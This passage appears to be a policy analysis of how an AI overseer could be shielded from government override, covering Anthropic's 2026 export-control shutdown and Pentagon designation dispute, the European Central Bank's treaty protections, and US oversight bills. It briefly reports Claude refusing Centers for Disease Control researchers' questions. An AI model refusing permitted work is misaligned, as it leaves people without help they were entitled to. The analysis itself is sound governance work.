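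On Friday 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person", including its foreign employees. The letter ended about 24 hours of hurried exchanges and gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's account in Rasser (2026), *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

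The order relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the deemed-export rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country. It is unsettled whether this rule covers someone who types questions into a model. Rasser cites a Harvard Law Review analysis for the point that the software never leaves the American server. The 2018 act also exempts most export-control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging an agency in court, so even an affected company has few ways to contest the evidence.

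Legion LegalTech, a customer, was the first to sue, and said that losing the models threatened its survival. On 23 June it argued that no statute could support the order, citing the major questions doctrine and an amendment to the 1977 emergency-powers act that protects the exchange of informational materials.

Meanwhile Anthropic negotiated, and in the last week of June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the conditions in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

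The controls ended a week after Legion sued, leaving the company with much less to ask a judge for. Courts can sometimes rule on an order that has ended, as the D.C. Circuit did in the Campbell plant case, and Lutnick's threat to reimpose the controls gives Legion an argument that a court should still rule.

Foreign governments had no say in this. British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. A European Commission spokesperson said that security measures should not discriminate against partners.

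In June, government officials asked OpenAI to give its new model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed and delayed the full public launch. "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal," its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote. The government had just forced a competitor's models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than advice. This restriction also ended within weeks, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026).

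### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Earlier in the year the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had pressed Anthropic to remove safeguards. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a special usage policy that allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These bans were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the department's systems.

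In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He might instead compel it to supply Claude without limits under the Defense Production Act, the emergency law that had come up in the Federal Reserve's 1951 dispute with Truman.

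At 3:47 p.m., about an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

The government's main argument is about military command. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Armed forces have good reason to avoid a supplier that might refuse a task during an operation. Anthropic accepted that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help with the switch.

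Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the penalties in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026). She found that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum claiming that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic's undisputed evidence showed that it had no access to a model after delivery. Lin also noted that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

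On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The two rulings rest on nearly the same facts:

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Need for a hostile motive | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted | To punish criticism of the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
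| Procedural steps the department skipped | A serious error | A harmless error |
| Result | Permanent ban on the designation | Designation stands |

The difference in wording explains only part of the disagreement. According to the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court asked whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved. The court gave weight to an episode in which Claude had refused researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

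The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the second statute also requires malicious intent. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that American companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

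For now the department can keep Claude out of its contracts, while Lin's order blocks the wider ban. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that, after the ruling, the government could use a law aimed at compromised suppliers against American companies whose usage limits conflict with its needs. If an AI overseer required developers to keep such limits, a company could lose its defence business for complying.

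### Overrides in both directions

Anthropic is a private company, not an overseer, but the two cases show which powers the government could use against an overseer. In February the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping two usage limits. If an overseer had required those limits, the punishment would have undermined its decision. In June an export order stopped Anthropic from offering Fable 5, whose safeguards the government considered too weak. The order would have overruled any overseer that had approved the model.

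An override that tightens the rules may well improve safety. The British tests suggest the worry about Fable 5 was more than a pretext, and the government obtained a promise to report malicious activity. Officials also feared misuse by military and intelligence agencies in China and Russia, and CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. They had no milder legal power available because the new testing scheme was voluntary.

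Critics object mainly to the method. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call it "presidential regulation" and, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rule-making. The June order fits all three criticisms. The Commerce Department did not publish Lutnick's letter, nobody had to defend the evidence before an independent body, and the controls were imposed and lifted within 18 days, on terms that the department can change.

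Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, also sees a danger of capture, in which private interests steer public decisions. In his account, one company's private report to a cabinet secretary set off the shutdown of another company's product, and no neutral body checked the claim. Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it had reasons to want the model to succeed. But a company's motives would matter much less if an independent body had tested its claim.

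He wants Congress to create a review agency with graduated emergency powers, so that a narrow jailbreak might lead to a required fix and closer monitoring instead of a worldwide shutdown. This is a good security argument for oversight, since officials in June had few options between doing nothing and switching off two models. But unless Congress also limited how officials can use export controls and supply-chain laws against AI developers, a president who disliked the agency's decision could still use them.

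## Treaty protection of the European Central Bank

Most independent overseers depend on the law of one country. An ordinary majority in the West German parliament could have ended the Bundesbank's independence, and six judges ended most removal protection in the United States. The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets monetary policy for the euro countries, owes its independence to treaties among the 27 European Union members. No single government can rewrite those treaties, so the ECB is a good test of whether an international agreement can protect an overseer from its own governments.

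### The treaty articles

The main rules are in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and in the ECB's statute, a protocol with the same legal force:

- **Article 123** bans monetary financing. Neither the ECB nor a national central bank may lend to a government or another public body, or buy debt directly from one.
- **Article 130** forbids the ECB, the national central banks and their decision-makers to take instructions from governments or EU institutions. Governments also promise not to try to influence them.
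- **Article 282** makes the ECB independent in using its powers and in managing its own finances, so a government cannot punish it by cutting its budget.
- **Article 14.2 of the statute** lets a country dismiss its central bank governor only if the governor can no longer do the job or has committed serious misconduct. The governor or the ECB's Governing Council can challenge the dismissal at the EU's Court of Justice within two months.

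EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016) bans central banks from giving governments overdrafts or "any other type of credit facility", with no exception for war or emergency. Ukraine could suspend its own ban in 2022 by changing its law, but no euro country can do the same.

The national governors need protection because they sit on the Governing Council, which sets interest rates for the euro area. The Council also includes the ECB's six Executive Board members, who serve a single eight-year term. Under the *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (EUR-Lex, 2016), only the Court of Justice can remove a Board member early, and only at the ECB's request, so no European government can start the process against the ECB's president. In the United States, the president moves first to remove a Federal Reserve governor, who then has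 to sue, as Lisa Cook did.

National governors are more exposed when their terms end, because a term can be as short as five years and governments can renew it. Peter Kažimír's first term at Slovakia's central bank expired in June 2025. He remains in office, but the government can replace him without proving misconduct as soon as it agrees on a successor. One coalition party wants to reappoint him and another refuses, according to *President*, an October 2026 report by the Slovak news agency TASR.

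### How governments could change them

Article 48 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* provides two ways to amend these rules. In the ordinary procedure, a conference of governments must agree on the change, and every member state must then ratify it. A simplified procedure skips the conference but still requires a unanimous vote of national leaders and approval in every member state.

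The simplified procedure can amend only Part Three of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which contains Articles 123 and 130 but not Article 282, which is in Part Six. Article 21.1 of the statute repeats the ban on monetary financing, so the ban would remain in force even if governments used the simplified procedure to repeal Article 123.

If each of the 27 governments were 90% likely to support an amendment and decided independently, the chance that all of them would agree would be about 6% (0.9^27). This estimate is too low because real governments bargain with each other, but even an amendment that every government wants takes a long time. In March 2011, during the euro debt crisis, EU leaders agreed to add a short paragraph to the treaty allowing a permanent rescue fund. The paragraph took effect in May 2013.

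Parts of the statute are easier to change. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers vote, can use ordinary legislation to amend a list of technical articles, including the one on how the ECB trades in financial markets. The articles on independence, dismissal and monetary financing are not on that list.

### Fraud investigators and a suspended governor

The first big test came when the ECB tried to extend its independence. In 1999 the EU gave its new anti-fraud office, OLAF, power to investigate inside EU institutions. The ECB decided that only its own staff would investigate fraud at the bank, and the European Commission sued. The question in case C-11/00 was whether the ECB's independence exempted it from general EU law.

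The Court of Justice held in July 2003 that the European Central Bank's independence did not shield it from investigation by OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office. According to the court's press release, *The Court annuls decisions of the European Central Bank* (2003), independence protects the tasks the treaty gives the bank but does not exempt it from every other rule. The ECB had not shown how a fraud investigation would interfere with those tasks. Three weeks later the bank accepted that OLAF's rules applied to it, according to Agence Europe's *European Central Bank accepts it will have to let OLAF carry out* (2003).

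The ruling probably made the ECB safer. A central bank that investigates only itself gives its opponents a reason to demand control over it, and the court's condition still lets the bank object to an investigation that actually affects its decisions.

The second test involved a criminal accusation, which governments can also misuse. In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption office suspended Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the country's central bank, while it investigated him for bribery. He and the ECB both challenged the suspension at the Court of Justice, in the first cases it had heard under Article 14.2.

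Latvia had not formally dismissed its central bank governor, so the court had to decide whether a temporary ban on working counted as removal from office. It held that the ban did count, because otherwise a government could keep a governor out indefinitely by calling the measure temporary. The court then asked whether there were "sufficient indications" of serious misconduct. It left his guilt to the Latvian courts and accepted that investigators might sometimes need to suspend a governor. But Latvia had sent no evidence for the bribery accusation, and the documents it sent after the court's president asked for them at the hearing contained none either.

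On 26 February 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the suspension (*The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank*, 2019). Rimšēvičs returned to work the next morning (The Baltic Times, *Rimsevics returns to work at Bank of Latvia*, 2019). The protection worked, though it took a year. It also went further than the protection Cook has received so far, because the US Supreme Court did not examine the evidence against her.

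### Bond purchases and the German court

Article 123 bans direct purchases of government debt, but the statute lets the ECB buy bonds from investors in the market, which can have almost the same economic effect. If a government sells €10 billion of bonds to banks on Monday and the banks know that the ECB will buy them on Friday, the banks are only passing money from the ECB to the government.

The *Gauweiler* case (C-62/14) concerned the limits of the ECB's powers. In September 2012, as investors worried that the euro would break up, the ECB announced that it would buy the bonds of troubled countries, with no fixed limit, if those countries accepted the conditions of a rescue programme. Peter Gauweiler, a conservative member of the German parliament, and others complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which thought the plan was probably unlawful and referred the case to the Court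 of Justice.

In June 2015 the Court of Justice upheld the plan on the condition that investors could never be sure the ECB would buy. The bank had to wait some time after a government issued a bond before buying it, and could not announce its purchases in advance. The German court accepted this in 2016. By then the announcement of the plan had itself brought borrowing costs down, and the ECB had not needed to buy any bonds under it.

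*Weiss* (C-493/17) concerned a programme that the ECB actually used. From March 2015 the ECB bought government bonds across the euro area to raise inflation, which was well below target, and by late 2019 it held about €2.1 trillion of them under the programme. Heinrich Weiss and other German complainants argued that this was economic policy, which belongs to governments. The Court of Justice upheld the programme in December 2018, relying partly on the ECB's own limits, such as a rule against holding more than a third of any one country's bonds.

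This time the German court refused to follow the ruling. On 5 May 2020 it held by seven votes to one that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers, because its reasoning on proportionality was incomprehensible. It also found that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed the effects of its purchases on savers, house prices and government budgets. The German judges did not find a breach of Article 123, but they ordered the Bundesbank to stop taking part in the purchases after three months unless the ECB supplied the missing assessment.

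The German court also told the country's government and parliament to press for that assessment, even though Article 130 bars governments from trying to influence the bank. The ruling was the most serious threat to the ECB's legal protection, although Germany is the country best known for defending independent central banks.

The dispute ended without anyone formally backing down:

1. In June 2020 the Governing Council discussed the benefits and costs of its purchases and published an account of the discussion.
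2. The ECB let the Bundesbank pass internal documents to the German government and parliament.
3. In July the parliament voted that these met the court's requirements, and the Bundesbank went on buying bonds.
4. In spring 2021 the German court rejected applications to enforce its ruling further.
5. In June 2021 the Commission opened proceedings against Germany for breaking EU law. It closed them in December, after the German government formally recognised the authority of the Court of Justice and promised to do what it could to prevent a repeat.

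By dealing with the Bundesbank, the ECB avoided having to accept that a national court could give it orders. The compromise was sensible, but it did not resolve the underlying disagreement. The German government cannot instruct its constitutional court, so its promise does not prevent another such ruling. Germany wanted to keep the euro working, but a government that wanted to override the ECB might have used the same ruling as an excuse.

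### The loan for Ukraine

The nearest thing to a wartime test came in autumn 2025. Ukraine was running out of money, and the EU had frozen about €210 billion of Russian assets after the 2022 invasion. Of that, €193 billion was at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors, according to CER's *The Ukraine Reparations Loan*, a think-tank analysis.

The Commission proposed to use the cash that had built up at Euroclear for a €140 billion loan to Ukraine, which Ukraine would repay only if Russia paid reparations. But Euroclear would still owe the money to Russia's central bank, and member states had to renew EU sanctions unanimously every six months. If one country refused, or if a peace deal ended the sanctions, Euroclear might have to pay Russia at once. Member states would guarantee the loan, but Commission officials doubted that governments could raise so much cash quickly.

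The officials therefore asked the ECB whether it could lend to Euroclear's banking arm in an emergency. The ECB refused, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, *ECB refuses to provide backstop for €140bn Ukraine loan* (2025). The account of the private exchange comes from unnamed officials, but the ECB stated its legal objection on the record, saying that such a proposal "would likely violate EU treaty law prohibiting monetary financing".

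Central banks lend to banks every week, and Euroclear's banking arm is a bank, but the ECB's internal analysis reportedly found that this loan would in effect pay an obligation of the governments that had guaranteed it. A 1993 EU regulation, reproduced by Lexploria, defines the banned credit to include "any financing of the public sector's obligations vis-à-vis third parties". The ECB's reading fits that definition well, although no court has tested it.

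The Commission did not fight the ECB. Thomas's *EC Seeking Alternative Backstop For Ukraine Loan* reports that on 2 December 2025 the Commission's chief spokesperson, Paula Pinho, said it was looking at other ways to provide the cash. Later that month EU leaders dropped the plan for the time being and agreed to borrow €90 billion on the capital markets instead. The Brussels Times' *EU approves €90b loan for Ukraine as 2026 funding conditions emerge* (2026) explains that the debt is backed by the margin between the EU's spending limits and its actual spending, and that 24 of the 27 states take part. The loan provides €60 billion for defence and €30 billion for Ukraine's general finances.

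Hungary then delayed the loan to Ukraine. Its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, accused Ukraine of blocking Russian oil deliveries through a damaged pipeline, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax, *EU Envoys Prepare Finalization of Ukraine Loan, New Russia Sanctions* (2026). Hungary dropped its opposition in April 2026, after an election removed Orbán, and the Council approved the last piece of legislation on 23 April (Anews, *Deadlock over*, 2026). The EU paid the first €3 billion in June, according to ABC News' *EU releases 3 billion-euro loan package for Ukraine's recovery* (2026).

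The treaty let the ECB reply that the law did not allow what the Commission was asking. Unlike Marriner Eccles in 1942, the bank did not have to judge the war. In terms of the game of chicken, the treaty had committed the bank to refusing before the Commission asked.

It was still a fairly mild test, because the EU is not at war, the Commission was asking rather than demanding, and governments had another way to raise the money. Belgium was also blocking the plan for its own reasons, so the ECB's refusal may not have decided the outcome. The ECB has not yet faced a case in which an invaded euro country had no other lender.

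The pressure may return. Officials and commentators were again discussing the Russian assets in September 2026, though the Commission said the assets were not its focus, according to Euronews' *Russian assets not the focus now, Brussels says as calls grow louder* (2026). At the end of October, the EU moved to speed up €45 billion for Ukraine because Kyiv was again short of money, according to Euronews' *EU to fast-track €45 billion for Ukraine amid acute financial crunch* (2026).

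### Accommodation under an intact treaty

Critics of the ECB argue that its bond purchases amount to monetary financing. By mid-2022 the ECB and the national central banks held nearly €5 trillion of bonds from their main purchase programmes, most of it government debt. During the pandemic they bought roughly as much government debt as euro-area governments added. The ECB also exempted its pandemic programme from the one-third limit on each country's bonds, which the Court of Justice had counted as a safeguard in *Weiss* 15 months earlier. In the critics' view, the treaty stopped only the most direct form of such financing, and the ECB could relax the other limits by itself.

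The criticism is right about the law. Neither the treaty nor the court prevents the ECB from buying very large amounts of government debt, as long as it buys on the secondary market and sellers cannot be certain that it will buy their bonds.

The ECB's bond purchases alone don't show that governments controlled the bank, because inflation was mostly below its target from 2015 to 2020 and buying bonds suited both the bank and the finance ministries. A better test is what the bank does when its interests conflict with theirs. In June 2022 euro-area inflation was 8.6%, government debt was above 90% of GDP, and higher interest rates would be expensive for every finance ministry. The ECB stopped adding to its holdings and raised its deposit rate from −0.5% to 4% in 14 months. Critics can fairly say it began late, several months after the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve. But a bank under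 fiscal dominance would not have raised rates by 4.5 percentage points.

The treaty only partly explains why the ECB raised rates. It protected the bank's leaders from dismissal and instructions, but they still had to want to do so. Leaders who wanted to help governments could have delayed the increases much longer without breaking Article 123.

### When the rule is wrong

Because no government can remove the treaty rule, it is also hard to correct. In September 2026 a Latvian appeals court upheld Rimšēvičs's six-year prison sentence for bribery and money laundering, according to Daily Baltic's *Appeals court upholds prison sentences in Rimšēvičs bribery case* (2026). He denies the charges. If the Latvian courts are right, the treaty put a corrupt official back in charge of a central bank until his term ended in December 2019.

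That is a drawback, although Latvia could have avoided it by sending the Court of Justice some of its evidence. The Court required only "sufficient indications", far less than a criminal conviction needs. Kažimír's case is harder. A Slovak court found him guilty of bribery in May 2025, and he has stayed in office while he appeals. Slovakia's president says he will dismiss Kažimír if the conviction becomes final.

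Unanimity is a larger problem when circumstances change. A euro country facing invasion might have good reason to borrow briefly from its central bank, as Ukraine did, but would need the consent of 26 other countries to do so legally. EU borrowing is the alternative, but one hostile government delayed the money for Ukraine by months.

The EU treaties divide the rules on the European Central Bank, keeping the bans and protections almost fixed and leaving the technical articles open to ordinary legislation. An AI treaty would need this division even more. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can change that number as technology develops. A treaty that fixed such a figure would soon be out of date, and any state that benefited from the old figure could block a correction.

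### What an AI treaty would need

The ECB's protection depends on the member states having a stake in it. If Latvia's government controlled the governor of its central bank, it would gain a say in interest rates across the euro area, and if Italy's central bank financed the Italian government, prices would rise in Germany too. An AI treaty could rest on a similar shared interest, because a dangerous model released in one country can harm people in the others. But a government can also gain from a lax regulator at home, since its own companies move faster, and close allies may prefer sharing that gain to complaining about it.

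Under a treaty between the United States and China alone, each side would have a strong interest in the other's compliance and a weak interest in its own. Countries without leading laboratories would make better enforcers. Some, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, have leverage because the Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes most leading-edge chips.

A court also has to be able to bind the government it rules against. Latvia let its governor return within a day because EU law takes precedence over national law and defying the court would have damaged its position in the EU. In the United States, by contrast, the Supreme Court held in 2008 that Texas did not have to follow a judgment of the International Court of Justice, because Congress had not passed a law to enforce it. A US president can also withdraw from a treaty, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic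 Missile Treaty in 2002 after six months' notice. The EU treaties contain no procedure for giving up the euro without leaving the Union, which would be very damaging for a member state. An AI treaty would need a comparable penalty for leaving, such as the loss of access to chips or to members' markets.

Finally, the ban has to be clear enough that an official can refuse without a long argument. Anyone with the records of a transaction can usually tell whether a central bank lent money to a government. It is much harder to establish whether a model is "too dangerous". A ban on releasing any model above a certain size without a named body's written approval would be easier to check. But like Article 123, it could be evaded through its wording. A government could, for example, let companies use an untested model internally without "releasing" it.

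None of the current arrangements or proposals has all of these features:

| | States with an interest in enforcement | Court | Clear prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 27 | Court of Justice | For some uses, such as social scoring, but not for releasing a dangerous model |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Many, though few have leading laboratories | None of its own | No |
| US–China dialogue on AI | Two | None | No |
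| Draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | A coalition led by the United States and China | Relies mainly on verification by members | A cap on the computing used in training |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published its draft in 2025. The draft has the clearest prohibition, but no government has adopted it, and the institute's researchers acknowledged that the political will did not exist. The Council of Europe convention leaves out national security, where race pressure is strongest.

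The EU has come closest to giving an AI regulator this kind of protection. It already has the court and the member states that such protection requires, but Parliament and a qualified majority of governments can rewrite the AI Act. To protect an AI regulator as the ECB is protected, the 27 governments would have to write its independence and a specific ban into the treaties, and every member state would have to ratify the change. The regulator could then keep an American model off the European market, but it could not stop the US government from approving that model for use in the United States.

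## Testing designs for an AI overseer against each form of override

The American proposals for an AI overseer are ordinary laws or executive arrangements. None would protect the overseer by treaty, the way the European Union protects its central bank. The proposals differ most in who could stop a dangerous model: a cabinet secretary, a private board, a new agency or nobody.

### Who could stop a model

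The most developed proposals in the House are in the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would write CAISI into law and let its director license private auditors. Large developers would have to hire these auditors to assess their safety practices twice a year, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the audit rules would expire after three years.

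Their formal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), followed on 23 July. It would give the licensing power to a new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department and cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed auditor, so a well-funded laboratory with little revenue could build a dangerous model without one.

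Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody would approve models before release. An auditor that judged a model an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, lists the many duties the under secretary's office would have and argues that the bill does little to set it up.

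Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), CAISI would have to test the most capable models before release and could recommend changes, but it could not block them. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is much stricter. Government examiners would test models themselves, against minimum standards that could never fall below a level already set, and only the government could impose binding consequences. ARI leaves open which agency would do this.

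In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a private standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Google's plan would have laboratories submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, under which the body would report to the SEC.

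*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the fullest version of this design. All American frontier developers would have to join a self-regulatory organisation and pass its tests before releasing their models. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on its board by two or three seats, and a federal agency built around CAISI would supervise the organisation.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a new federal agency instead. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until that agency exists. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat just elected to the Senate from Michigan, also proposes an independent AI safety agency.

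California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier models, but only the Illinois law, SB 315, requires outside audits.

### What can pass

In November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

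But Trump keeps his veto until January 2029. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. Any law passed before then will probably be one he is willing to sign, and he is unlikely to sign one that restricts him.

Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act for the new Congress and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to her changes. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing their own audit, transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers. The new version would let stricter state laws stand, according to the summary she published on 19 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). It would also make developers disclose how much AI systems are helping to build their successors. She has not released the full text.

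Audits and incident reports have the best prospects, because members of both parties have sponsored them. The private body is the only design with a backer in the Treasury, but binding rules would still need a statute. A new agency looks unlikely before 2029 unless a disaster changes Republican minds. Even Democrats are divided over who should write the bills, since some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against a special AI committee that would take work from them.

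### The president wants a refused model released

Suppose one of these designs is law in 2028. An American laboratory finishes a model that has broken into the software that runs a power grid in tests. The overseer withholds approval until the laboratory adds safeguards, which will take ten weeks. The president says a Chinese rival is weeks ahead and the American model must be released now.

Under the FRONTIER Act or OpenAI's blueprint, there would be almost nothing to override, because the laboratory would not need approval to release the model. OpenAI's blueprint would at least require the laboratory to publish the test findings and its response to them. The FRONTIER Act could stop the release only if the commerce secretary chose to suspend the model.

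An instruction from the president would work immediately on the secretary, who is a member of the cabinet. He must consult the under secretary before acting but does not need the under secretary's agreement. He must also send Congress a copy of every emergency order within three days, but that rule does not require him to report a decision not to issue one.

The head of a new agency could refuse an instruction. ARI's rule against lower standards would help, since nobody could lawfully relax the standard for this model. But an obedient official could still find that the model met it. The president could not instruct a private board, but he could instruct its supervisor, and Thomas would let a developer appeal from the board to the supervisor and then to a federal court. If the supervisor cleared the model, the developer would have no reason to go to court, so a court would review the decision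 only if the statute let the board or a state appeal.

The president could then quickly end the new agency's resistance by dismissing its leaders, whom the president could almost certainly fire at will since the Supreme Court's FTC ruling. The FRONTIER Act's definition of the under secretary mentions neither a fixed term nor protection from dismissal. The president could not dismiss a private auditor, but the under secretary could revoke its licence. One ground for revocation in the bill is that new technology has made the auditor's methods obsolete, which an official could claim about almost any AI test. Under Thomas's plan, only the board could remove its governors.

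The private board is more vulnerable to vacancies. New governors would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones, and the supervisor could veto anyone they chose. Suppose the board has 12 independent and 10 industry governors, as FINRA's does, with staggered five-year terms, so that two or three independent terms expire each year. A supervisor that vetoed every independent replacement but accepted the industry ones would end the independent majority within a year. Letting governors stay until a successor takes the seat would prevent this.

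That is too slow for a president who wants the model this month, so he might try the Pentagon. The FRONTIER Act excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a danger that came only from the military's own use would not justify a stop order. ARI's rules would apply no matter who used the model. Thomas suggests making compliance with the private body's standards a condition of federal purchases, but the president could drop that condition unless Congress wrote it into law. Military approval could then become a route to public sale unless the law ruled that out. The Energy Department's test reactors raise the same worry.

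Officials could classify the finding about the power grid more easily if it came from a government agency than from an auditor the developer had hired. But the FRONTIER Act would exempt the auditor's reports to the under secretary from freedom-of-information requests, so the public might learn little from the auditor either. A private board's staff would need security clearances for the most sensitive cyber and biological tests, and the executive branch could refuse to grant them.

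An exemption would be the open way to override a refusal, but no design includes a clause for releasing a refused model. The FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint concentrate on the opposite danger, an official who stops a model without good reason. A final stop order under the bill lapses after 90 days unless the secretary renews it. ARI's emergency halt lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. These are sensible limits on a president who wants to punish a company, but they also mean that a president who wants a model released only has to let the order expire.

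Finally, he could ask Congress for a new statute, which a Democratic House could refuse to pass. An expiry date in the oversight law would help him because he could veto its renewal. The Great American AI Act's audit rules would end after three years and ARI's whole scheme after nine, unless Congress renewed them. By contrast, expiry dates gave Congress leverage over surveillance because the government wanted that programme to continue.

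State officials are the hardest for the president to reach, since he can neither instruct nor dismiss a state attorney general. But an audit requirement does not by itself stop a release, and the federal government can pressure states in other ways. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by a fellow Republican, and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over Colorado's AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one. A December 2025 executive order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

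### How each protection has fared

Most of these protections have already met a determined government somewhere, and the results are mixed.

| Protective feature | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal only for cause | Federal Reserve, 1951 and so far in 2026; Latvia's central bank, 2019 | Reichsbank, 1939, after charter changes; nuclear commission, 2025; FTC, 2026 |
| Control of something the government needs | Federal Reserve, 1951; European Central Bank, 2025 | Reichsbank, which had promised to buy arms bills |
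| A clear legal ban | European Central Bank, 2025 | Reichsbank's lending cap, evaded from 1934; Ukraine's ban, suspended in 2022 |
| Rules that need foreign consent to change | European Central Bank | Reichsbank, 1933 |
| Freedom to publish a disagreement | Federal Reserve, 1951; Bundesbank, 1997 | Privacy board, 2007, when the White House edited its report |
| Separating safety from promotion | Nuclear commission after Three Mile Island | Nuclear commission since 2025 |
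| Specific duties in a statute | Reactor safety committee since 1957, now with less work | No clear failure |
| A legal right to see the records | Weapons-plant safety board, 2019 | British surveillance commissioners, who missed MI5's breaches |
| A board with a quorum | No clear success | Privacy board, 2025 |
| Approval by judges with life tenure | Surveillance court, which forced changes | Surveillance court, which approved error-filled wiretap requests |
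| An expiry date on the government's power | Telephone records, 2015 | Section 702, 2026, when surveillance outlasted the law |
| Court review of an emergency | Michigan coal plant, 2026 | The same case, since the ruling came over a year late |
| A private board with binding powers | Never tested | Never tested |
| A fallback if courts strike down the protection | Never tested | Never tested |

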